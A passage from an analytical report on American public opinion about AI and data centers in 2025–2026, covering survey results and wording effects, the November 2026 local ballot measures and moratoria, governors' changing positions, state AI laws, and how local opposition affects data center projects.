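Opinion kept worsening on other measures. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the rise may have come from people who previously had no opinion. In Navigator's polls, favourable views of AI fell from 49% in December to 42% in September, while unfavourable views rose from 41% to 51%. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited,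 and it doesn't ask how strongly they feel, so its measure could miss some of this shift.

Opinion on data centers moved much faster. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and opposition among them rose 12.5 points, so a change in who answered can't explain the increase. Navigator's figure for opposition rose from 32% in December to 58% in September. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls such opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment", so the trend may not hold in Europe or Asia.

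### Explanations for the trend

Fear of job losses rose over the same period. Pew found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21%.

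Electricity bills are the most common explanation for opposition to data centers. Of the opponents in Quinnipiac's poll, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the poll listed only those three reasons, so opponents couldn't choose a dislike of AI itself.

Seb Wride of Public First thinks the opposition to data centers reflects growing concern about AI in general. His firm surveyed 2,007 adults in August with ITIF, a pro-technology think tank. ITIF's *Data centers are Americans' least favored form of development* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers face more than the usual local resistance to a large building because they have become the visible target in a wider dispute over the speed of AI development.

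An AI Policy Institute survey provides some evidence for Wride's view. When respondents chose between a local data center with no AI-specific rules and no data center at all, 57% chose to ban it. Only 38% did when the plan included safety rules for the data center's AI systems and worker retraining, neither of which would lower electricity bills or save water.

In Annenberg's surveys, however, opposition to data centers rose by 12 points while expectations of AI's impact barely changed. Heavy users of AI were far less likely to expect a negative impact from it than people who never used it (29% vs. 54%), yet they were almost as likely to oppose a data center nearby (60% vs. 64%). General worry about AI probably accounts for part of the opposition, but local costs seem to explain its sudden growth better.

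Many people distrust large technology firms. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of respondents don't trust these firms at all to do what is best for society when developing data centers, and they call this distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the rules AI companies propose for themselves are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public.

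Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Their estimate holds perceived risk constant, which would hide the effect of distrust if it affects support for regulation mainly by making AI seem more dangerous. The United States may also differ from the other six countries.

The effect of executives' warnings on public opinion is harder to assess. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown by September. Late that month, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. But in February, 63% had already said it was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The comparison is rough because Pew offered a "not sure" option,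 which 16% chose, but it shows no obvious jump. The warnings may have confirmed existing fears more than they created new ones.

### How a question can manufacture a majority

The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. An advocate of a ban could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose one, without mentioning that most voters preferred safety standards.

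The best-known figure on pausing AI comes from Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for a halt to the most advanced systems. According to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by an advocacy group, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. That is close to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation, and many of those people would probably accept safety standards instead.

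Agree/disagree questions tend to produce even larger majorities, partly because some people agree with whatever statement they hear. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. This proposal is quite close to the temporary ban, which only 21% chose over standards. "Smarter than humans" is a higher bar than "more powerful than today's", but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole 61-point gap.

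The same problem affects questions about danger. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, a Cobb County Courier article by the researchers who ran the poll, reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI will threaten the future of humanity. That is about twice the share who called extinction likely or a high risk in other polls, though a threat to humanity's future could also mean something milder than extinction.

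Leaving out a neutral answer can turn a plurality into a large majority. In early March, Gallup found 71% opposed to a local AI data center and 27% in favour, as Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports. Annenberg's survey, running at the same time, found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% who chose "neither". Annenberg would have found about the same as Gallup if its neutral respondents had been forced to choose and had split nearly four to one against.

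Verasight's highest figures may also be partly due to the answer options it gave. It reported that 89% support independent review of powerful systems before release and 11% oppose it, which leaves nobody undecided. When the AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory safety testing before release, 71% were in favour, 13% were against and the rest were unsure. When Verasight offered "not sure" on other questions about AI safety, about a third of people chose it.

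A pollster can also leave out a policy's drawbacks. People have little reason to oppose testing if they aren't told that it might delay a useful medical tool or make a chatbot more expensive. Public Citizen cites a 2025 Gallup survey that did mention a drawback, and 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. That is good evidence that people will accept slower progress in the abstract, but weaker evidence about whether they would pay higher prices or give up a tool they use at work.

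Loaded wording can bias survey answers. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. In one question, respondents had to choose between helping American workers, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF objects that this leaves out the possibility that both workers and companies gain, and that the survey described an economy "already rigged for the elite" before measuring people's views. Question order can also bias answers, even when the wording is neutral. People who have just answered three questions about electricity prices will probably give bills more weight when asked about a data center.

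ITIF is right about the dichotomy, but its own reading of the survey is selective. It treats the near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) as the true public mood, and dismisses the 69% who expected superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful as answering a "science-fiction hypothetical". The two results come from different questions, so both could be accurate.

Wording sometimes matters less. In 2023, YouGov gave three random groups different versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58% with no arguments, 61% with an argument in favour and 60% with arguments on both sides. But none of the versions offered safety standards as an alternative to a pause, and offering that alternative seems to affect support more than adding arguments does.

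### What survives every wording

A poll's questions are a better reason to distrust it than its sponsor is. The AI Policy Institute has a clear interest in the subject, but its figures for safety testing are lower than Verasight's, and it published the result that weakens the case for a ban. Public Citizen mostly reports other organisations' numbers, but they don't support its summary that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". In the Future of Life Institute survey it cites, only 17% said that expert-level AI should never be developed.

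| Position | Lowest support | Highest support |
|---|---|---|
| The government does too little to regulate AI | 65% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring) | 76% (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin) |
| Tests or reviews before powerful AI is released | 65% (AI Policy Institute, formal review) | 89% (Verasight, independent review) |
| No new data center nearby, February–March 2026 | 49% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, with a neutral answer) | 71% (Gallup, in the Washington Examiner) |
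| A halt to more powerful AI until it is safe | 21% (AI Policy Institute, against standards) | 64% (Future of Life Institute, pause) |
| A federal ban on state AI rules | 16% (AI Policy Institute) | 31% (YouGov (2026)) |

Demand for more regulation and for checks before release is consistent across different samples and question formats, as is the lack of a majority for blocking state laws. When YouGov put a plainly worded question to 1,099 adults in the spring, 31% supported blocking state laws, 40% opposed it and 30% couldn't answer. Opposition reached 57% in a poll that Public Citizen cites, but that question was about putting the ban into a military spending bill, and some people may have objected to using that bill. Majority support for a pause disappears when people must choose between a halt and safety standards.

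Differences between age groups are also unreliable. The AI Policy Institute found that voters under 35 were the least concerned about AI (41%) and those over 65 the most (73%). But in the ABC poll, people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society. The institute recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join. Such panels may represent young adults poorly, and machine-written answers get into them more easily than into randomly recruited panels like the Ipsos one ABC used.

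Individual answers are only moderately stable. Annenberg asked the same people about AI's impact on the country in the spring and again about four months later, in the summer. The correlation between their answers was 0.64, which means the spring answers account for about 41% of the variation in the summer ones. The national average stayed almost the same, but some people had changed their minds, and others had probably never had a firm view.

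Democrats and Republicans do agree about AI, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which is nearly true for an off switch for the most powerful systems, favoured by 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. But when Annenberg asked in the summer whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said yes. Answers to that question partly reflect opinions of the Trump administration, so the gap might narrow or even reverse under a Democratic president without anyone changing their mind about AI.

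## Evidence from votes, laws and consultations

American governments restricted data centers in 2026 as the public turned against the facilities. They have done much less to regulate AI models, although majorities at least as large support such regulation in surveys. Officials seem to respond to public opinion about AI when voters can see what is being decided, and much less when the decision is technical.

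### Forty wins in 41 local contests

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local contests over data center measures, and the side that wanted to limit development won 40, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the contests by what each measure would do.

| What the measure would do | Contests | Result |
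|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Ban some data centers, such as large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Introduce zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Require a public vote on certain developments | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition (advisory) | 2 | Approved |
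| Express support (advisory) | 7 | Rejected |
| Open land to data centers | 5 | Rejected |
| Uphold a village's terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

The review requirement was in Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where the side against development lost. Nine of the contests were advisory, so officials could legally ignore the results. The side against development won 31 of the 32 binding contests. Some of the other measures are mild. In Perry, Ohio, for example, a developer can still build a very large data center, but must give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax breaks.

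The contests also cover fewer than 41 communities, because four of them were in Wilmington, Ohio. The city council there had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents gathered signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. Another count, in Lundry's (2026) *Data Center Doldrums*, lists 47 measures on the same day. The restrictive side won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Places that hold such votes are probably not typical, since many already had a project or a petition to argue about. But 73% is close to the 76% of voters nationwide who told NBC and CBS exit pollsters that they opposed a data center in their community.

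Support for restrictions depended on the measure's wording and type. In Lundry's count, the restrictive side averaged 76% when the measure used the words "data center" and 64% when it didn't. It averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers at all, but only 51% on procedural rules, such as requiring a public vote on big developments. About 75% of Harwood's 430 voters rejected one such proposal. Most proposed rules for AI models are also procedural, so they might do worse on a ballot than polls about AI safety suggest.

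These results are weaker evidence that policy responds to public opinion than they look, because in most of the contests voters made the decision themselves. In Wilmington and in Ashville, Ohio, voters overturned their own local officials' actions, with about 80% voting to do so. In a national survey by the polling firm TrueDot, 28% of voters said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves.

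### Why AI came last among reasons for a vote

Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found after the election that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, the same voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Other polls, most of which Lundry collects, gave very different results on how much the issue mattered.

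| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1% AI |
| TrueDot | Most important issue in the vote | 3% data centers, 14th of 15 issues |
| AP | Whether data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| NBC | Whether AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

Voters could name only one top issue in the TrueDot survey, but in the NBC poll they could call any number of issues major factors. In that poll, 90% called government corruption a major factor, and 89% the cost of living. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and has an interest in a low number, but Cygnal's result is even lower.

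TrueDot also tested the effect of question wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% reported any influence. A figure like NBC's 56% may therefore include many people who said the issue influenced their vote only because the pollster brought it up.

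The local landslides are compatible with Cygnal's 1%, because people voting on a local measure decide only that issue. In Wlezien's model, the data center then has a weight of 1, whereas in a race for Congress the cost of living may easily outweigh it. Broadly consistent with this, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

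An issue can also stop affecting votes because the candidates agree on it. If both candidates are equally far from a voter's position on data centers, the issue can't affect her choice between them, however much she cares about it. In Ohio, both nominees for governor published plans in August to hold developers to tougher standards. A low figure in a post-election poll could therefore partly mean that opponents of data centers had already persuaded the politicians.

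It is unclear whether data centers decided any important race. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters punished Donald Trump's party for his support of data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after running ads that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". But Democrats gained hundreds of state legislative seats across the country, so many candidates who campaigned on the issue might have won anyway. Reason also cites an analysis that found Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, though this may be because candidates in difficult races were more willing to try the issue.

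The advocacy group Climate Power released an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That advantage doesn't show how many votes the issue won for Democrats.

### Local and state moratoria

Moratoria passed by city and county governments are better evidence than referendums that officials respond to public opinion, because officials chose to adopt them. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, reports that a research lab affiliated with the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states by early November. Local governments passed 73 of them in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more in those three months than in the first five months of the year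 combined. The lab found only 28 from September.

The timing fits the jump in opposition that Annenberg found between the spring and the summer, when local governments were passing the most moratoria. However, a surge in developers' proposals could explain both trends. Residents would have had more projects to object to, and councils would have needed time to write rules even if nobody had complained. Local governments often said they passed moratoria to get that time. The influence of public opposition is hard to separate from the need for new rules, since angry residents were packing the meetings where officials voted.

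The most common length for a data center moratorium is one year, but some cities have since gone further. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 six days after the election to extend its moratorium until the end of June 2027, and that Memphis has been working on permanent regulations. In California, where the state was slow to regulate, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and late October, according to *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026).

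The number of moratoria is a poor measure of how much construction they prevent, because a council can ban data centers where nobody plans to build one. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the delayed projects total 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. Local officials may be responding to public opinion mostly where they give up little by doing so.

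*As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) reports that in June, state bills to restrict data centers were struggling to pass while local opponents were winning. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order that paused environmental permits for the largest data centers for one year, making New York the first state with a statewide moratorium. She said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", among other costs, according to *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026). Three weeks later, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that other governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow her.

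Federal policy moved in the opposite direction on 3 December, a month after the election, when Trump signed a bipartisan law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure, including power plants. Data centers usually don't need federal permits, so state and local governments will still decide whether most of them get built. The law doesn't clearly defy public opinion, though, since new power plants could help hold down the electricity bills that opponents of data centers complain about.

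### Governors who turned against data centers

Several governors who had courted data centers turned against them before the election. In November 2025, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced a $40 billion investment by Google and called his state "the epicenter of AI development". By June 2026 he was telling a rural audience that Texas must keep AI data centers out of their neighborhoods. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until the grid operator had audited the projects waiting to connect, as Heatmap's *Should You Trust a Politician’s Pivot on Data Centers?* (2026) recounts.

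Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, changed course almost as sharply. He introduced a fast-track permit programme in November 2024 with a data center among its first three projects, and in June 2025 he said his administration was "all in on AI". In August 2026 he took data centers out of the programme. He also required developers to meet standards, such as paying the full cost of their electricity, to qualify for a tax exemption.

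Other governors targeted tax breaks. Katie Hobbs of Arizona got legislators to suspend a sales tax exemption that she had voted to create as a legislator, and J.B. Pritzker of Illinois halted new exemptions until lawmakers tightened the rules. Wes Moore of Maryland said he would ask lawmakers to repeal his state's exemption.

Levy (2026), in *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics*, describes how opponents attacked both Abbott and Shapiro over data centers, and both men made some of their biggest changes in the last three months of the campaign. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and elsewhere, read the changes as signs of mounting public resistance, but he was inferring this from their timing and acknowledged that he hadn't seen either governor's private polling.

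Fear of losing doesn't explain Shapiro's case well. A Quinnipiac poll in July found that 56% of Pennsylvania voters approved of him and 34% disapproved, and the attacks did not seem to help his opponent. Only 24% approved of his handling of data centers, while 34% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. He is considering a run for president in 2028, according to Inside Climate News' *Will Josh Shapiro's Data Center Past Haunt his Political Future?* (2026). He may have been thinking of that election rather than his current race.

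The governors may also have been responding to new information. Shapiro blamed an "unacceptable number of speculative proposals", and Texas was losing more than a billion dollars a year to its tax break. Cindy Holscher, the Democratic nominee for governor of Kansas, had voted for such incentives as a state senator, but in September she said she would vote differently "based on the information we have now". Fear of voters and new information could both have played a part, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

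Politicians are less likely to have caused the shift in opinion, the reverse causation that worried Page and Shapiro's critics, because Governors Abbott and Shapiro had spent months promoting data centers while the public turned against the projects. Changing their positions didn't guarantee success. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new approvals, while Shapiro won. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, a candidate who made a one-year moratorium central to her campaign narrowly lost to David Crowley, who wanted local communities to have a veto but also saw economic benefits in data centers.

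### Laws on AI models

States have passed laws on AI models too, but these require less than most people say they want. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require independent testing before a model's release.

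New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and industry groups lobbied against it. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Seven months later, she stopped permits for the largest data centers by executive order. She was bolder on data centers, the issue that more voters could see, but the comparison isn't perfect because opposition to them grew a lot between the two decisions.

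The main federal fight has been over preemption, or whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the question of who should regulate AI remained open, and according to Mills, the 2026 election renewed it. At an event a week after the election, the campaigner Nick Penniman was still calling for a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them.

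| Decision | Opinion in 2026 surveys | Match |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which rely mainly on disclosure | 65% to 89% want tests or reviews before release | Partial |
| The Senate's vote against blocking state laws | 16% to 31% want to block them | Good |
| Trump's order against state laws | 16% to 31% want to block them | Poor |

These decisions came before the surveys, so the surveys can't show what officials believed about public opinion at the time. The match between the survey results and the Senate's vote could also be a coincidence, since state officials of both parties had their own reasons to defend their powers.

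Republican leaders also face less pressure from their own supporters over AI models than over data centers. In an October poll for CNBC, nearly 55% of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. But 40% of the same group opposed a data center within ten miles of their home, and 29% supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

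### What happens to public comments

Governments also invite the public to comment on AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations. The United States asked about AI models whose makers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), Colombia about a national plan for ethical AI, and Australia about responsible AI in general.

Very few people responded to the consultations. Australia received 510 comments, Colombia received 73, and the United States received 326, or about one for every million residents. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the published submissions and firms sent 24%. In Colombia, 58% of respondents came from academia and only one respondent was classed as an individual.

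The way governments ran the consultations probably limited how many people responded. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which would put off most people without a professional interest. Colombia's consultation lasted just over a week, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft plan. Australia allowed two months and held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. The final report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, came out during Australia's consultation and may have encouraged more people to take part.

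Aaronson and Moreno then looked for evidence that governments had used the comments. The American agency's report mentioned the consultation but didn't show how the comments had influenced the report. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed. The ministry said comments had improved the plan, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and highlighted no changes. Australia published a response that linked public concerns to specific actions, such as setting up a temporary group of experts to design safeguards.

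Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which at least showed how the comments had contributed to one decision. The study also can't show whether the other two governments ignored the comments or failed to document how they used them.

Even a government that followed the comments closely might not be following public opinion, because respondents choose to take part and many have a stake in the outcome. In the American case, anonymous commenters strongly favoured openly available AI models, but that is weak evidence of what the average American thinks. A decent survey is a much better measure of what the public wants, though respondents to a consultation can still give officials useful information, for example by pointing out a technical flaw in a draft.

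### Which theory fits best

The data center case broadly fits Page and Shapiro's account of responsiveness. Opinion shifted a lot on an issue people had noticed, and local governments and governors moved in the same direction. Some officials still had to be overruled, as in the Wilmington and Ashville votes.

Culpepper's theory of quiet politics explains more, because it also predicts the different outcomes for data centers and AI models. Data center developers lost when residents filled council meetings, while the laws on AI models that passed were milder than their first versions. Newsom's expert group resembles the committees that Culpepper describes, though less closely than a committee full of company managers would, because academics led it.

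Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. A town can refuse a building permit, but it has no practical way to test an AI model. Opponents of data centers can therefore appeal to thousands of local governments, while people who want safety tests depend on a few state legislatures and Congress. If AI models became as salient as data centers but the laws remained weak, that would favor this explanation over Culpepper's.

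Gilens and Page's theory of elite dominance fits the evidence on data centers less well. Some of the world's richest companies wanted to build them, but governors who had welcomed those companies changed sides. The companies may have lost less than this suggests, because the local bans had delayed few projects. Elite dominance explains the model laws about as well as quiet politics does, since organised business opposed the stronger versions.

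It is too soon to test the thermostat model's prediction that the new restrictions will reduce demand for more. In late November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a lower figure than the 76% in the exit polls, but the pollsters, questions and respondents all differed, so this is not evidence of a fall. A better test would be to repeat Annenberg's question in places with and without a moratorium.

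Many of the one-year moratoria will expire in the summer of 2027, when councils will have to replace them, extend them or let them lapse. If Culpepper is right, developers will do better then than they did in 2026, because fewer residents will turn up to argue about zoning codes and electricity tariffs.

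## Evidence from data center projects and investors

Local opposition stopped or delayed dozens of American data center projects in 2026. Developers had probably spent little on most of them, though, and data center construction still reached a record in the first half of the year. So far, opposition seems to have affected the location and timing of construction more than the amount. There is much less evidence that public opinion moves the share prices of AI companies.

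### How opposition becomes a cost

A developer has to pay for rights to the land, engineering studies, lawyers and an application for a grid connection long before it knows whether it can build. Suppose a project needs $50 million of this early spending, and will be worth $250 million if officials approve it and nothing if they refuse. With a 90% chance of approval, the project's expected value is 0.9 × 250 − 50 = $175 million.

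If residents then organise and the chance of approval falls to 60%, the expected value drops to $100 million. The value falls by 43%, more than the one-third fall in the chance of approval, because the developer must spend the $50 million whatever officials decide.

Delay costs money even if it doesn't change the chance of approval, since $250 million next year is worth less than $250 million now. Opponents may also win concessions, such as a $20 million payment towards the town's water system if the project goes ahead. And lenders and shareholders who expect a long fight may demand a higher return.

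| What happens | Calculation ($ million) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of approval | 0.9 × 250 − 50 | $175 million |
| The chance falls to 60% | 0.6 × 250 − 50 | $100 million |
| 90%, a year late, discounted at 10% | 0.9 × 250 ÷ 1.1 − 50 | About $155 million |
| 90%, a year late, discounted at 15% | 0.9 × 250 ÷ 1.15 − 50 | About $146 million |
| 90%, on time, with a $20 million concession | 0.9 × (250 − 20) − 50 | $157 million |

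The project is still worth pursuing in every row, and the developer would break even with a 20% chance of approval. But most developers can choose between sites. If a county fifty miles away offers an expected value of $120 million, a fall to $100 million in the first town is enough to move the project there, which leaves the number of data centers in the country unchanged.

Carbon Direct, a climate consultancy, listed 46 data center projects that opposition had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* that officials formally denied only seven of them, while developers withdrew 20 before a vote.

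Developers can withdraw an application before a vote to shorten the wait before they can reapply. Google withdrew its proposal for a project in Indianapolis minutes before the decisive council vote in 2025, which let it apply again in three months instead of waiting a year after a refusal. But officials in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, voted 5–2 against letting a developer withdraw its application, then refused the project 6–1.

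Public opposition can still threaten a data center project after it is approved. In Warrenton, Virginia, the town council approved an Amazon data center 4–3 in February 2023. All four members who had voted for it lost their seats the following year, the new council reversed the approval, and a court ruled the permit illegal.

Opponents often lose, too. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met a local backlash this year. With a 50% chance of approval, the invented project would be worth $75 million. The estimate excludes projects that nobody objected to, so the average proposal has a better than 50%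 chance.

### The trackers and their totals

The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, which looks for opposition in local news, petitions and government filings. Its *Q1 2026* report counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opposition blocked or delayed that quarter. For the second quarter, the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

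The third-quarter figures in many news reports come from a different organisation, Relae (formerly Carbon Direct). Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that Relae counted 16 projects that stopped because of community opposition, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Johnson gives the total value since 2024 as $271 million but must mean billion, because McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the third quarter alone at $64 billion. McLaren also reports that local governments denied seven of the 16 projects and used zoning bans to stop four, and that developers withdrew the other five.

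| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

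The counts of 75, 45 and 16 can't be joined into one series, so the drop isn't evidence that opposition was collapsing. Relae's count of 16 leaves out delayed projects, and its published rules cover only AI data centers, generally of at least 100 megawatts. Its projects average $4 billion each, compared with $1.7 billion for Data Center Watch's 75. Even for the same quarter, Heatmap's total is twice Relae's.

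Comparisons within one series are safer. Two of the three series show a rise: Relae's count more than doubled in a year, and Heatmap found that developers cancelled more investment in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Data Center Watch's count fell between the first and second quarters, although opposition in Annenberg's surveys rose sharply between spring and summer. A project may stop months after the protests against it began, so the counts could lag behind the polls. A few very large projects can also account for most of a quarter's total.

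The trackers share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gutierrez took the baseline list of projects from Data Center Watch and the yearly totals (six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025) from Heatmap. Those totals and the more than 20 further cancellations by May 2026 add up to at least 52, but the dataset has only 46 projects.

### Blocked, delayed or moved next door

Data Center Watch now sells its project-level data, but its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025), named each project. The total, which is unrelated to Relae's $64 billion, consists of $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. The report counts a project as blocked if officials refused a permit or the developer withdrew because of opposition, and as delayed if opposition disrupted the schedule but the developer was still seeking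 approval.

A single project in Arizona accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion in blocked projects. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in spring 2024 and announced a similar project nearby that August, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a nearby replacement as a separate project, so the blocked total still includes the full $14 billion and would be about $4 billion without it.

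Another developer, DC Blox, withdrew a $500 million proposal near Richmond, Virginia, and three months later proposed a project a third of the size on the same site. Data Center Watch still listed the original as blocked, though its own rules count a revived project as delayed. The residents did gain something, since the new building would stand farther from their homes.

The delayed total depends just as heavily on one project, a $24.7 billion development in Prince William County, Virginia, which makes up more than half of it. The total also includes a $3 billion project that county officials had already approved.

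Adding up several reports can mean counting the same project twice, once when opponents delay it and again when they stop it. The Virginia development may be an example. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mention in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that Compass, one of its two developers, has since withdrawn from a project in the same county.

Relocation also raises a fairness concern, because developers may move contested projects to poorer towns that resist less. Most of the 46 communities in Gutierrez's dataset were close to the national average in income and racial makeup, and only two were poor enough to meet a federal threshold for concern about environmental burdens. But the dataset has no comparison group of projects that went ahead, so it can't show whether contested projects end up in poorer towns.

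### Announced money and real money

A headline about a "$2 billion project" refers to the planned construction cost. If officials refuse the project, the developer loses what it has already spent and the profit it expected, but it can invest the rest of the $2 billion elsewhere. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, reviewed projects that protests had stopped or endangered in the first six weeks of the year. It found that nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure for any of the cases it described.

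Many proposed data centers would never have been built, even without opposition. The American Public Power Association reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the American pipeline at 241 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with only 33% under active development. In Texas, companies had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new users, mostly data centers, to a grid whose record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that opposition often stops speculative projects like these but rarely slows projects that are funded and under construction.

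Their own forecasts support this. In the six months to June 2026, their estimate of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1%. Their estimate of the capacity that other firms would build and rent out changed by less than 5%.

But a forecast for the end of 2026 would miss most of the damage. Knuhtsen and colleagues say a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so the proposals that failed in 2026 might not have opened until 2029 or 2030. They also wrote before the third quarter, when cancellations rose in both Relae's and Heatmap's counts.

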